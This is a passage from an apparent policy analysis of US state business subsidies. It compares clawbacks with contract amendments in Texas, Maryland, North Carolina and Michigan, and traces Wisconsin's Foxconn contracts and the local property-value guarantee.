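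Agencies may also give such conditions less attention. The Texas office did not always verify that companies had made the investments or opened the facilities they had promised. In 2014 it began using a risk assessment to choose companies for site visits, but it left out three projects, with awards worth almost $100 million in total, that had no requirement to create direct jobs.

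## How often is money recovered, and how often is the deal rewritten?

An agency that finds a company short of its job target can demand repayment, or it can amend the contract so that the company is no longer short. States often publish their clawbacks but not their amendments, so a list of recoveries may leave out much of what happened after companies missed their targets. Texas is the best place to compare clawbacks with amendments because Jensen and Thrall obtained the amendments there.

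### Amended contracts in Texas

In November 2017, Jensen and Thrall asked the governor's office for every Texas Enterprise Fund application and contract. The fund had made 164 grants. The state had amended 56 of the contracts, about a third, and Jensen and Thrall could read 48 of those. By then 61 companies had paid a clawback or made a similar repayment, so amendments were nearly as common as repayments, and some companies had both.

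The governor's office listed the clawbacks on its website, but as far as Jensen and Thrall could tell, neither the state nor any journalist had ever made the amendments public. They sorted the amendments into four kinds, which sometimes overlapped.

Technical changes were the least common. A food manufacturer, for instance, changed the name on its contract from Siro Group USA to Cerealto Group USA. Dow Chemical's amendments were more substantial. Texas counts a company's new jobs only above a threshold, the number of people the company already employed in the state. It lowered Dow's threshold because Dow was transferring staff to another company, moving out more jobs than it had promised to create.

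Other amendments lowered the job target itself. In 2008, a year after signing, Lockheed Martin's target fell from 800 jobs to 550 and its grant from $5.48 million to $4 million. The price per job rose 6 percent, from $6,850 to about $7,270, so by the test suggested earlier this was close to a fair trade.

A third group changed the schedule. Continental Automotive kept its job targets but got two more years to meet each one, which moved the final deadline from December 2016 to December 2018. Martifer-Hirschfield Energy signed its amendment on 31 January 2009, the day its first compliance report was due, but the amendment only gave the company until April to create ten jobs.

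The most common kind of amendment broadened the definition of a job. Comerica had received $3.5 million in 2007 to move its headquarters to Dallas and create 200 jobs. A 2012 amendment let it count jobs at two subsidiaries. It could also count 15 executives, including the chief executive, if they moved to Dallas or Houston. Those executives could make up 7.5 percent of the target, and their salaries would help Comerica meet its wage requirement. State auditors found Comerica's job figures accurate in 2014, which showed that the company was counting correctly but not whether the definition was still demanding.

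### How much did the amendments excuse?

Jensen and Thrall suspect a bait and switch, in which a company publicly promises jobs and then privately backs away from the promise. Some of the timing is consistent with this, as in one case where the state lowered a company's job requirement one day before the deadline.

Jensen and Thrall tested statistically which companies tried to keep their records secret. Companies contested the release of records for 45 of the 164 grants. Those with amended contracts were 15 to 24 percentage points more likely to contest it, and those that had paid clawbacks were 12 to 15 points less likely. The sample is small, and some results lost statistical significance in tests that controlled for other factors, such as the size of the investment.

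The pattern is less clear when we separate the amendments by type. Only 2 of the 11 companies with lower job targets and 1 of the 13 with later deadlines fought disclosure, although these companies had apparently retreated furthest from their promises. Companies with broader job definitions fought hardest. These results fit Jensen and Thrall's guess that a company has less to hide after a public clawback, since 9 of the 11 companies with lower targets and 8 of the 13 with later deadlines had paid one. The guess is plausible, but they made it after seeing the results, and it rests on a few dozen companies.

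The same numbers are evidence against the idea that amendments usually let companies escape a penalty. SpaceX, for example, renegotiated its contract, still fell short, and had to repay money. Jensen and Thrall also report that most changes led to a smaller grant as well as fewer jobs. This seems inconsistent with their own count, in which only 11 companies had their job targets lowered and broader definitions were the most common change. The safer conclusion seems to be that Texas generally lowered the grant when it lowered a job target.

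Cutting the grant matters because it changes where the company's loss appears. Suppose Lockheed Martin had ended up with 500 jobs, and that its contract required repayment in proportion to the shortfall (both assumptions are invented). Under the original contract, it would have been 300 jobs short of 800 and would have owed

300/800 × $5.48 million = $2.06 million

Under the amended contract, it would first have lost $1.48 million of its award and then owed

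50/550 × $4 million = $0.36 million

The total loss is $1.84 million, only about a tenth less than before, but the state's list of clawbacks would show $0.36 million instead of $2.06 million. An amendment like this leaves most of the penalty in place but keeps most of it off the list. Broadening the definition of a job, by contrast, can let the company keep the whole grant, and then the list shows no clawback.

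### What Texas got back

The Texas governor's office has promoted the Texas Enterprise Fund's clawbacks as a reason to keep financing it. Sechler (2019) reported in *Promotion of Texas Enterprise Fund Focuses on ‘Clawback’ Provisions* that the state had recovered about $36 million over two years. The fund awarded about $61 million to new projects over roughly the same period.

The $36 million includes money returned through amendments and terminations as well as clawbacks, so it is not a measure of penalties. Jensen told Sechler that the state would probably have recovered more if it had not let companies quietly reduce their obligations.

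A useful recovery rate would measure how much Texas got back of the money it had paid to companies that then missed their targets. The $36 million is 6 percent of the $609.4 million that the fund had awarded since 2003, but that figure compares two years of recoveries with more than fifteen years of awards. The state had not yet paid some of those awards, and many went to companies that kept their promises. Facebook, Oracle and Samsung's Austin chip business all ended their contracts early because they had already met their goals.

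Two of the failed deals show how much the answer can vary between contracts.

| | eBay | Dropbox |
|---|---|---|
| Award | $2.8 million | $500,000 |
| Jobs promised | 1,050 | 170 |
| Jobs created | 138 (13%) | 67 (39%) |
| Never paid | $1.4 million | none |
| Returned | about $200,000 | about $430,000 |
| Kept | about $1.2 million | about $70,000 |
| Kept per job created | about $8,700 | about $1,000 |

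eBay delivered a much smaller share of its jobs than Dropbox but kept far more money for each one. It had been promised about $2,700 a job and ended up with more than three times that. Dropbox ended up with about a third of its promised rate. A list of clawbacks would nevertheless make Dropbox look like the worse failure, because it returned more money. In eBay's case, Texas saved seven times as much by not paying the second half of the award as it did by clawing back part of the first.

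### The lists in Maryland and North Carolina

Maryland's list of clawbacks, dated January 2026, has 11 entries from fiscal years 2020 to 2025. They total about $3.3 million, and Sinclair Broadcasting accounts for almost $1.5 million. The list is incomplete, since a larger repayment by Under Armour in 2022 has no entry of its own.

In fiscal year 2025, Maryland recovered about $1.43 million from four companies. All four recoveries came from Advantage Maryland, the fund behind Under Armour's loan, and equaled almost 11 percent of the $13.4 million the fund granted that year in ten awards. They equaled 1.2 percent of the $120.7 million in all 831 awards the Maryland Department of Commerce counted that year, but that total includes 190 tax credits for research spending and many other awards with no job target. Neither percentage is a true recovery rate, because the money recovered in 2025 came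 from awards made between 2018 and 2022.

The same fund's 2014 accounts, described earlier, come closer to a recovery rate because they follow a group of conditional loans and grants to their outcome. Of the $28.8 million that had been either repaid or forgiven by then, companies had repaid 39 percent, a much higher share than the annual lists suggest. But this rate doesn't distinguish money forgiven because companies met their original targets from money forgiven after the state lowered the targets.

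The North Carolina Department of Commerce's *Clawback Report* (2023) gives more detail, listing what each recipient owed, what it repaid and why. It has 35 entries for the state's two main programmes for companies between 2007 and 2022. These total about $7.9 million, of which companies had repaid all but $6,000. The department pursued even small amounts, including $1,612 from the aircraft maintenance firm Timco.

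The collection rate is nearly 100 percent, but the report covers "clawbacks received", so it would omit any company that missed its target and was never billed, or whose contract the state had amended. The report also doesn't give the number of grants, so there is no way to tell whether 35 repayments is a lot. It covers only programmes that the department administers. For instance, it lists $1.5 million for Dell, although state and local officials together recovered $28 million from the company.

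About 70 percent of the $7.9 million repaid came from projects that had closed or otherwise ended. Only $1.4 million, in 14 repayments, came from companies that had missed their job goals. This fits the suggestion that officials find it easier to enforce a condition when there are no jobs left to protect, although a closed plant also owes more than one slightly short of its target.

Companies sometimes repaid because they wanted another subsidy. The engineering company ABB returned $705,000 as a condition of a new North Carolina grant, and the drug maker Novo Nordisk returned about $130,000 so it could start another project eligible for one. Maryland used the same leverage with Choice Hotels, but waived a $12,311 clawback on condition that the company complete a new agreement to expand or stay. The prospect of future subsidies can give a government leverage, as an unpaid instalment does,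 but only over companies that expect to seek another award.

Some of the recovered money came from local governments rather than companies. North Carolina often pays grants to towns and counties, which pass on the benefit to an employer, and the local government owes the state if the employer doesn't create the promised jobs. Vance County owed $750,000 under one federally funded programme and still had $310,000 to pay. Local governments owed nearly all the outstanding debt on the list. The state recovers its money this way, but local taxpayers may have borne the loss if their council could not get the money back from the employer.

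### When a company performs for a while and then stops

A company that never opens its factory has little basis for disputing repayment. Disputes are more likely when it has delivered some of the promised jobs, or all of them for only part of the agreed period. The outcome then depends largely on the repayment formula in the contract.

Maryland used several formulas to calculate what the companies on its list had to repay. CD Capital, an exhibitions company, was three jobs short and repaid $6,719, including interest. The defence contractor Northrop Grumman was 199 jobs short and repaid $149,250 of a $7.5 million tax credit, or $750 for each missing job. But Sinclair returned its entire $1.3 million award with interest. The training company Mosaic Learning also returned all of its $300,000, though the state waived the interest because the company blamed the pandemic.

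Under North Carolina's Job Development Investment Grant, a company must keep operating at the site for at least 150 percent of the grant's term, or the state can recover what it paid. A company with a ten-year grant could meet every job target, collect its last payment, close in year 14 and still owe money. Business lawyers object to this kind of result, as Kutak Rock did. But without the condition, the company could leave as soon as the payments stopped, and the public would lose the later years of employment that may have justified the subsidy.

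If such a dispute reaches court, the company can argue that full repayment is a penalty. American contract law generally does not let a party collect a sum far out of proportion to the harm a breach caused, and a company that met its commitments for nine years out of ten may have given the state most of what it wanted. The state can reply that it is only taking back money the company never fully earned. A sliding scale that reduces the debt with each year of performance leaves much less to dispute.

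Courts are less likely to help a government whose contract has no such condition, as Corsicana and Navarro County found after Gander Mountain's store closed.

### Michigan's battery and electric-vehicle projects

Most of the recoveries so far were small and followed ordinary business setbacks. Michigan's recent failures were much larger. From 2022 the state offered very large subsidies for electric vehicle and battery projects, several of which then shrank or collapsed.

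*$1.8 Billion for 602 Jobs* (Hohman 2026) reviews the eight largest subsidy deals under Michigan Governor Gretchen Whitmer. Hohman wrote it for the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in the state that opposes such subsidies. By mid-2026 the state had transferred about $1.75 billion, and the projects had created 602 of the 20,595 jobs announced, or 3 percent. The table splits Hohman's spending figures into money for companies and money for the local agencies that bought and prepared sites for them.

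| Project | Paid to companies ($m) | Paid for sites ($m) | Jobs announced | Jobs created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiat Chrysler | 10 | 0 | 6,433 | disputed |
| General Motors and LG | 600 | 66 | 4,000 | 408 |
| Ford, several plants | 0 | 0 | 3,200 | 0 |
| Gotion | 0 | 24 | 2,350 | 0 |
| Our Next Energy | 70 | 0 | 2,112 | 48 |
| Billerud | 0 | 0 | none (1,240 to keep) | 0 |
| Ford, Marshall | 0 | 779 | 2,500 | 146 |
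| Mundy Township | 0 | 201 | none | 0 |

The 3 percent figure depends on debatable choices. State reports credited Fiat Chrysler with 3,850 jobs at one Detroit plant, for which the company received $10 million. Hohman leaves them out because the state later dismissed other parts of the deal, which suggested to him that the subsidy had not caused the hiring. Including them raises the total to 4,452, or 22 percent. A news summary carried by FIPA covers a different group of Michigan projects, in which ten companies with awards of $1.74 billion reported creating 1,846 jobs in 2025. All of these figures are far below what politicians announced.

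A company can also announce more jobs than its contract requires. General Motors and LG announced 4,000 but had to create only 3,200. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Job subsidy deals have 91% failure rate* describes an older Mackinac study of front-page announcements from 2000 to 2020, which led to 10,889 of the 123,060 jobs promised. Because the study counts announced jobs, it is good evidence that announcements are unreliable, but it can't show how many companies broke a contract.

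Quentin Messer, who runs the Michigan Economic Development Corporation, replied to Hohman in the Detroit News. He compared critics to a new employee who complains that his first pay cheque isn't his whole annual salary. He also cited a W.E. Upjohn Institute study estimating that LG's battery plant in Lansing would bring residents $2.53 in benefits for each dollar of state support. The Mackinac Center answered in *How does MEDC chief’s defense of business subsidies hold up?* (2026) that the Upjohn estimate assumes the project delivers what it promised. It added that four of the eight deals were already dead, and that the others would produce about 4,900 jobs even if they met all their current targets.

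Messer also wrote that the incentives were "milestone-metered and performance-based", and that no money would leave the treasury without performance. He was right about most of the awards to companies. Excluding General Motors and LG, the state had offered companies about $945 million and paid only $80 million. The paper maker Billerud cancelled its project and received none of the $200 million the state had offered. Ford gave up $100.8 million in incentives for its existing plants, reportedly as a condition of getting money for its new battery plant in Marshall.

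But he was wrong about the sites. The state had committed about $1.1 billion to buying and preparing land, and had paid out almost all of it. In Mundy Township, a local developer received about $200 million to prepare land for a Sandisk chip factory. Sandisk decided not to come. It had signed no deal for the site, so the state had no promise to enforce and nobody to claw the money back from.

Michigan has also reduced several of its promises. In 2023 Ford cut its planned jobs in Marshall from 2,500 to 1,700, and the state cut its award from $210 million to $166 million. The award per job rose from $84,000 to about $98,000, so this amendment was more generous than Lockheed Martin's, although Ford had not collected any of the money by mid-2026. The state had also spent $779 million on the site, which brings the public cost to about $556,000 for each of the 1,700 jobs.

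In September 2026 the state board that approves these deals scaled back its incentives for Our Next Energy (Jackson 2026, *Michigan Strategic Fund looks to future of battery, auto parts supply industry*). The company had created 48 of the 2,112 jobs it was meant to create and was laying off staff. The smaller award limits what the state might still pay, but does not by itself recover the $70 million the company already has.

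Gotion, the American subsidiary of a Chinese battery maker, is the clearest case of enforcement. Michigan had pledged $125 million to the company for a battery plant near Big Rapids and $50 million to a local agency for land there. Residents objected to the company's Chinese ownership, voters recalled the local officials who supported the plant, and the new township board withdrew its support. Gotion sued the township. According to WYBR's *MEDC approves final Gotion settlement, ends battery plant project*, the state declared a default in September 2025, after more than 120 days without eligible activity at the site, and the attorney general demanded repayment in January 2026.

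The dispute ended in a settlement on 30 November 2026. The local agency will return its unspent grant money, about $26 million, with roughly $2 million in interest (Mencarini 2026, *MEDC board agrees to settlement with Gotion over failed EV battery deal*). Gotion will not repay the roughly $24 million spent on land. Instead, it must transfer the roughly 270-acre site to the state's land bank and pay the outstanding property taxes and bills.

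Michigan's recovery rate depends on what is counted. The state kept or got back about 86 percent of the $175 million it had pledged, mainly because it had never paid out $125 million of it. It got back just over half of the $50 million it had paid out, because the local agency had not yet spent $26 million. From Gotion itself, the state recovered land but none of the subsidy in cash. Settling for the land may still have been sensible, since Gotion could have blamed the township for the delay and the state would have faced a long lawsuit.

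Michigan has much more at stake with General Motors and LG, which have received all $600 million of their award. General Motors received $480 million of it, then sold its share of the Lansing battery plant to LG and dropped its plan to build electric vehicles at Lake Orion. The state board approved the change of ownership in March 2025. McKinley (2025), in *Michigan Strategic Fund Board approves amendments to support manufacturing jobs*, presented the change as good news, with LG keeping a commitment to at least 1,360 jobs in Lansing. Unlike the Texas amendments, this amendment was public from the start.

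By mid-2026 LG had reported 408 jobs in Lansing, and the state had recorded none at Lake Orion. The companies may still reach 3,200 jobs, but the Mackinac Center noted that if they don't, Michigan cannot ask for its money back until 2030. Michigan has no instalments left to withhold before then.

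## What happened to the Foxconn deal in Wisconsin?

Michigan paid General Motors and LG in full before it knew whether they would create the jobs. Wisconsin promised Foxconn a much larger subsidy in 2017, but made most of it conditional on performance. Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that makes electronics for other brands, said it would invest $10 billion in a screen factory in Mount Pleasant, Racine County, and employ 13,000 people, but it never built that factory.

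The state offered tax credits that Foxconn would earn by hiring and investing. State and local governments also paid in advance for land, roads and water pipes. Foxconn guaranteed part of the local spending by promising to pay property tax on a value of at least $1.4 billion, even if its campus was worth less.

### The 2017 contract

In spring 2017 Foxconn invited Wisconsin and several other states to bid for a factory making liquid-crystal display (LCD) panels. It described two possible plants, and Wisconsin agreed to subsidise only the larger one, a "Generation 10.5" plant. The generation refers to the size of the glass sheets a plant handles, which for Generation 10.5 is about ten square metres, enough for six 75-inch televisions. The Wisconsin Department of Administration's *Eligibility Determination for the Electronics and Information Technology Manufacturing Zone Credit Award* (2020),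 a memo by state budget staff, notes that the three-page agreement between Governor Scott Walker and Foxconn's chairman mentioned this plant nine times and no alternative.

In a November 2017 contract, the Wisconsin Economic Development Corporation (WEDC), the state's development agency, offered three Foxconn companies up to $2.85 billion in tax credits over 15 years. Up to $1.5 billion was for jobs, at 17 percent of each eligible employee's wages, excluding pay above $100,000. Up to $1.35 billion was for investment, at 15 percent of what Foxconn spent. If the credits exceeded Foxconn's state tax bill, the state would pay the difference in cash.

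To earn any job credits, Foxconn needed 260 eligible employees by the end of 2018 and 520 by the end of 2019. The minimum would rise to 10,400 starting in 2027. The early minimums were lenient, since the contract anticipated 2,080 employees by the end of 2019. Missing the minimum reduced the investment credit but did not eliminate it. With 390 of the 520 employees in 2019, Foxconn could have earned 75 percent of that year's maximum investment credit.

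### Counting employees outside Wisconsin

State law required the legislature's auditors to review WEDC's checks on Foxconn every year for five years. The first review, the Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau's *Electronics and Information Technology Manufacturing Zone Program* (2018), came out before WEDC could award any credits. The auditors warned that WEDC's written rules broke both the law and the contract. Both limited credits to work done in Wisconsin, but the rules let WEDC count employees who lived elsewhere and were listed as "remote," "working at home" or "sales," if Foxconn paid them through its Wisconsin site.

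WEDC rewrote the rules, but the Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau (2019) found in a second report with the same title that they still allowed credits for work outside the state. The new rules used a definition from income tax law that counted all the wages of some people who worked only partly in Wisconsin. WEDC's head, Missy Hughes, replied that the agency had "explicitly disqualified" anyone who did not work in the state. The state auditor, Joe Chrisman, then published a point-by-point response, which WisBusiness' *WEDC disputes audit finding Foxconn still eligible for tax credits* called a rare rebuttal.

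The disagreement continued for another year. In the third report, the Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau (2020) calculated that WEDC could count all the wages of some employees who had worked in Wisconsin for as little as five days. The same rules excluded people who lived beyond the neighbouring states, even if they worked at the Foxconn site. WEDC also undercounted the wages of some high earners. It included only $16,667 of the $85,000 that Foxconn had paid one employee in two months, although all of it counted under the contract. Foxconn could therefore have received too much or too little under these rules.

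Foxconn chose and paid the accounting firm that checked its figures, as the contract required. In 2019 the firm did not carry out several checks that WEDC had requested, such as confirming that employees worked in Wisconsin. Its next review was more thorough and covered 93 employees. Of these, 25 had used their badges to enter a Foxconn building on fewer than five days in 2019. Of the 76 who answered a survey, ten residents of Wisconsin or neighbouring states had done some or all of their work outside Wisconsin, and two worked for a company that was not part of the contract.

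These problems cost the state nothing, because Foxconn had not earned any credits. It claimed 189 jobs for 2018, but WEDC counted only 113, well below the minimum of 260. The Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau (2021) found that WEDC had adopted all three of the auditors' latest recommendations by December 2021, and WEDC awarded the first credits later that month. Because Wisconsin paid on performance, its auditors had three years to correct the rules before any credits depended on them. In Texas and New Jersey, auditors found many of the errors after the awards.

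### The refusal of October 2020

In April 2020 Foxconn sent WEDC a list of 688 employees for 2019. Urban Milwaukee's *Foxconn Won't Get State Tax Credits* reports that Foxconn said 550 of its jobs counted towards the minimum of 520, while WPR's *State Says No Tax Credits For Foxconn Without New Contract* gives Foxconn's claim as at least 600. WEDC counted 281, but it did only a partial check because it had already concluded that Foxconn had not started building the promised factory.

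Foxconn said it had invested 2.8 percent of the $10 billion. It was putting up a much smaller building, which it called a Generation 6 plant. DSCC, a display-industry consultancy that advised the state, estimated that this building would have about 2.3 percent of the original plant's capacity and found that it was not equipped to make LCD glass panels. Foxconn had obtained a permit to use the building for storage, at least temporarily.

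In October 2020 WEDC told Foxconn that none of its work in Wisconsin qualified for credits. The missing factory mattered more to this decision than the missing jobs. WEDC estimated that $202.4 million of Foxconn's investment might have qualified if Foxconn had spent it on the right factory. At the contract's rate, it would have earned

0.15 × $202.4 million = $30.4 million

With 281 of the 520 employees, Foxconn could still have received up to 54 percent of the $192.9 million available for investment in 2019, or about $104 million. The job shortfall alone would therefore have left the whole $30.4 million payable. The contract's narrow description of the factory blocked the payment.

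The budget staff also explained why the state should not apply the old terms to a new project. Foxconn's revised plans involved more automation, so each job would have cost the state more. The state had originally expected to break even by 2042 if Foxconn employed 13,000 people. The legislature's fiscal staff had estimated that with 3,000 employees, the state would break even well after 2045.

The staff also noticed that Foxconn's headcount rose each December, when the state counted it, and fell in the following months. The contract required Foxconn to maintain employment for 180 consecutive months, so a December peak did not meet this requirement.

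Mark Hogan, then head of WEDC, had told Foxconn in early 2019 that it needed to apply for an amendment if it wanted credits for a different project, and state officials repeated this for more than a year. Wisconsin pressed for the amendment openly, whereas companies in Texas had obtained amendments that the public never saw. Foxconn held out, though it had little to gain from doing so once WEDC refused to pay.

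Politics may also have made refusal easier. Walker had campaigned on the deal in 2018 and lost to Tony Evers, who had criticised it and so could refuse payment without admitting a mistake of his own. Hogan had led WEDC under Walker, though, so the change of governor is not the whole explanation.

### The contracts of 2021 and 2025

Foxconn and the state agreed a much smaller contract in April 2021 and expanded it in November 2025.

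| | 2017 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum credits | $2.85 billion | $80 million | $96 million |
| Jobs | 13,000 | 1,454 | 2,616 |
| Investment | $10 billion | $672 million | $1.2 billion |
| Final year | 2032 | 2025 | 2029 |
| Maximum credits per job | $219,000 | $55,000 | $37,000 |

Cushman (2021), in *How Much Smaller is the New Contract Between Wisconsin and Foxconn?*, explained that Foxconn had to reach at least 80 percent of each year's job target to earn any of the new credits. For 2020 the target was 601 jobs, so the minimum was 481. The investment credit fell from 15 percent to 10 percent. According to WisPolitics, the governor's office said the job credit had also fallen, from 17 percent of wages to 7 percent, but the auditors still gave it as 17 percent in 2022. Annual caps limited the job credit at either rate.

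Foxconn no longer had to build a particular factory. It only had to run "a technology and manufacturing ecosystem", which could cover almost any business. The contract also added a fourth Foxconn company, FII, which had put up several buildings on the site. The state had refused to count FII's spending in 2020 because FII had not signed the original contract.

Foxconn has reached the new minimums in the years for which both numbers are available.

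| End of year | Minimum, 2017 contract | Minimum, 2021 contract | Jobs counted | Credits earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 260 | | 113 | none |
| 2019 | 520 | | 281 | none |
| 2020 | 1,820 | 481 | 579 | $28.8 million |
| 2021 | 3,640 | 747 | 768 | $8.6 million |
| 2024 | 7,800 | 1,163 | 1,242 | $10.5 million |

The 2020 figures need some caution because the headcount doubled in a year when budget staff thought Foxconn's employment in the state had probably fallen. The most likely explanation is that WEDC had started counting FII's employees and had stopped excluding people because of where they lived. Comerica's amendment in Texas had a similar effect by letting the bank count jobs at its subsidiaries.

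The parties signed the contract on 20 April 2021, almost four months after the date WEDC would use to measure the 2020 target. Foxconn already knew how many people it had employed and how much it had invested, and the credits for 2020 could no longer influence either. Those credits make up 46 percent of all the credits Foxconn earned by the end of 2024.

WEDC checked that first claim carefully. The accounting firm could not establish how many hours some employees had worked outside Wisconsin, so WEDC excluded all the wages of 69 people, including $4.4 million they had earned in the state. This did not change the job credit, because Foxconn's other employees were enough to reach the $2.2 million cap. WEDC also rejected 24 investments. The Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau (2022) found that WEDC had followed the law, the contract and its own rules in awarding the credits. The bureau reached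 the same conclusion about the credits for 2021 in the last of the five annual reviews that the law required.

The published totals for later years come from WEDC itself, which had verified 1,242 jobs, almost $717 million of investment and $62.9 million in credits by the end of 2024 (WEDC, 2025). Foxconn had exceeded the 2021 contract's investment target a year early but was 212 jobs short of its final job target.

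The second amendment came about five weeks before that target was due. WEDC announced that Foxconn would create 1,374 new jobs in return for up to $16 million in additional credits. That number counts from the 1,242 jobs at the end of 2024, so it includes the 212 that Foxconn had already promised for the end of 2025. The amendment therefore added 1,162 jobs to what Foxconn had promised in the 2021 contract, at a still low cost to the state of at most about $14,000 each.

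By then Foxconn had found a more promising business in Mount Pleasant, making AI servers. *Foxconn Claims It Will Add 700 Jobs in Wisconsin* (Schulz, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the company had more than 1,000 employees in Racine County. It planned to renovate one of its buildings and add about 700 jobs by mid-2027, although its architect called this number an estimate. Even if Foxconn added all 700 jobs to the 1,242, it would need another 674 by the end of 2029.

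### Land, roads and water

The village and county had to act before Foxconn met its commitments, because the factory needed land, roads and water to open. In 2017 they created a tax increment district, an area where local governments borrow to prepare land for development and repay the debt from the extra property tax that development brings. WPR, the state's public radio network, put the planned local investment at $764 million, which officials later raised to $911 million. Urban Milwaukee's *Local Costs for Foxconn Cut By 2%* gives a lower village estimate of $791 million, including interest and operating costs that local governments had not yet paid.

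Actual spending on roads and other infrastructure was smaller but still large. The district had spent about $146 million on it by the end of 2020, before the state replaced the original contract, and about $234 million by the end of 2024, according to the *Annual Tax Incremental District Report* (2025) by Ehlers, the village's financial advisers. The village and county owed $350.2 million for the district at the end of 2018.

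Foxconn paid for much of the land. BizTimes reported that local officials set out to assemble almost 3,000 acres. The village offered homeowners 140 percent of market value. Foxconn advanced $60 million in cash, and the village imposed $110 million of special assessments, which are charges on land that the owner or developer pays off over time.

The deal left the village with continuing payments for the water system. The factory was expected to need 7 million gallons a day, and Mount Pleasant agreed to make up the difference if water sales did not cover the cost of expanding the supply. A Better Mount Pleasant, a local campaign group, reported that the village would pay $3.5 million for water Foxconn did not use in 2021.

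The state had also spent money in advance by training workers, exempting purchases from sales tax and building roads near the site. State and federal taxpayers spent several hundred million dollars on the adjoining stretch of Interstate 94. Even excluding that work, budget staff thought in 2020 that state taxpayers had probably spent at least as much as Foxconn on improvements in and around the site. The state could withhold tax credits when the factory was not built, but it had no comparable way to recover its spending on roads.

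One local subsidy did depend on performance. Mount Pleasant had promised Foxconn a $100 million grant, with payments due to begin in 2023, if the company met the job requirements of the original state contract. The Village of Mount Pleasant's *Answers to Submitted Public Questions* (2022) explains that Foxconn lost its eligibility when the 2021 contract replaced those requirements. Here the amendment helped the public, because nobody lowered the village's condition to match the state's.

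### The property-value guarantee

Foxconn's guarantee was the village's main protection for the money it had already spent. From 2023 to 2047, Foxconn must pay tax as though its part of the district had gained $1.4 billion in value. If the actual gain is smaller, it owes a make-up payment:

(guaranteed value − actual value) × tax rate

For 2026, Ehlers calculated

($1,400 million − $410.3 million) × 1.562% = $15.5 million

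*Foxconn Paid Mount Pleasant $15 Million Make-Up Fee in 2025* (Conquest-Ware, 2026) reported that Foxconn had paid the first two bills, of $14.3 million and $15 million, by January 2026. To enforce the guarantee, the village only had to compare two property values and send a bill. It didn't need a headcount or a new finding of breach, as it would have with a job target.

The village also had security if Foxconn refused to pay. Racine County lists a mortgage on Foxconn's land and a further guarantee from a Foxconn affiliate, initially for $135 million. The unpaid state credits provided some leverage too. Gordon Hintz, a Democratic legislator on WEDC's board, told WPR that the 2021 contract would stay in force only if Foxconn kept its agreement with the local governments. The state had also backed 40 percent of the local debt with a "moral obligation", a legally non-binding promise to consider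 paying it.

By the end of 2024, Foxconn's part of the district had brought in about $35 million in property tax. The village and county had also received $14 million from the first make-up payment and about $40 million in special assessments. The outstanding debt had fallen to $245.8 million.

Much of the remaining recovery will come from Microsoft. In 2023 it agreed to buy 315 acres that the village had reserved for Foxconn, and it later bought about 1,000 more for data centres. Ehlers expects the district to collect $39.2 million a year from 2027, including $27.8 million from the areas where Microsoft is building and $7.9 million from Foxconn's. The village and county would then pay off the debt in 2033, and the district could close in 2039, eight years before its legal limit. Both dates could come sooner, because the forecast excludes the second phase of Microsoft's campus.

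The first data centre was finished by summer 2026. The Village of Mount Pleasant announced in *Microsoft Foregoes Data Center Incentive* that Microsoft would give up an incentive of $5 million a year, and that most of the money would go towards lower property taxes and capital costs.

Microsoft's arrival also helps Foxconn. The make-up payments stop once the main areas of the district gain $2 billion in value, which Ehlers expected to happen after the 2026 payment. Foxconn then gets its money back. Under Racine County's *Implementation Agreement to Enable a Third-Party Project in Area III*, the proceeds of Microsoft's first land purchase, about $50.1 million before closing costs, went to Foxconn as part repayment of its $60 million advance. Ehlers projects the following repayments in total:

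| Foxconn's payment | Amount repaid | When |
|---|---|---|
| Cash advance | $60.0 million | 2023 |
| Special assessments | $91.9 million | 2023 and 2033–2036 |
| Make-up payments | $44.8 million | 2036–2038 |

If that forecast is right, the make-up payments will amount to an interest-free loan to the village. Foxconn would lose only the use of the money for about 12 years. At an assumed interest rate of 4 percent, that delay would cost it roughly $17 million, much less than the apparent cost of $44.8 million. The guarantee still supplied cash while the district needed it, and Foxconn must wait for repayment until the district has enough in reserve to cover its debts.

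### Did the state save money or lower the target?

The conditions on Foxconn's credits kept Wisconsin from paying for jobs that never came, so the state did not need to claw anything back. Foxconn could have earned $2.85 billion, but by the end of 2024 it had earned $62.9 million. That was 2.2 percent of the original credits, for creating 9.6 percent of the jobs originally planned.

The $2.8 billion is a misleading measure of Wisconsin's savings because it was the price of a factory with 13,000 employees, which the state did not get. A better comparison is with enforcing the original contract, under which the state would have paid nothing. Foxconn's 1,242 employees in 2024 were only 16 percent of that contract's minimum, and without the factory it could not have earned investment credits either. By this comparison, the 2021 amendment had cost the state $62.9 million.

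The state lowered the targets to a level Foxconn could meet, and it set the 2020 target after the year was over. But it also cut the maximum credit per job by three quarters, which makes the amendment much less generous than it first appears. When Texas amended Lockheed Martin's contract, the maximum credit per job rose slightly. The 2021 Foxconn terms were public, and WEDC's board approved them unanimously, with support from both parties.

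How much the state gained from the $62.9 million depends on what Foxconn would have done without it. Hintz, a longtime critic of the project, supported the new contract partly because local governments had already spent so much that losing the company would have been costly. This is a form of time inconsistency, since spending in advance made the state more willing to compromise later. But Foxconn's threat to leave may have been weak, because it had already constructed its buildings and would have owed the guaranteed property tax even if they stood empty. Some of the jobs would probably have come anyway, particularly once demand for AI servers took off, but nobody could have counted on that demand in April 2021.

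The credits for 2021 onwards are therefore easier to defend than the $28.8 million for 2020, because they at least gave Foxconn a reason to keep hiring. The state may have had to offer the 2020 credits to persuade Foxconn to give up the old contract, but it offered them just six months after refusing to pay for the same kind of work.

The village took a greater risk than the state. If Microsoft had not wanted the land, Mount Pleasant would have depended on Foxconn to keep paying around $15 million a year, potentially until 2047, for a factory it had abandoned.

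## Did the conditions on US federal energy loans hold?

Mount Pleasant had a mortgage on Foxconn's land, so it could have taken the land if the company had stopped paying. Few governments get that protection when they give subsidies, but lenders routinely ask for it. Since 2009 the US Department of Energy has lent or guaranteed tens of billions of dollars for energy projects and car factories. The department's record shows whether conditions hold better when the government lends.

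The department had two programmes in the early years. One guaranteed loans for energy projects, and the other lent directly to companies making more efficient vehicles. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Consultation on Solyndra Loan Guarantee Was Rushed* (2012) explains that when the department guaranteed the whole of a loan, the Federal Financing Bank, a government corporation, had to supply the money. The difference between the programmes mattered less in those cases, because the federal government was both lender and guarantor.

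### What a lender has that a grant-giver lacks

A loan agreement contains covenants, which are promises about how the borrower will run its business while it owes money. The borrower might have to hold a minimum amount of cash or send the lender regular accounts. If it breaks a covenant, the lender can act before the borrower misses a repayment. A state that sets a job target gets no such warning, because the company cannot miss the target until the deadline.

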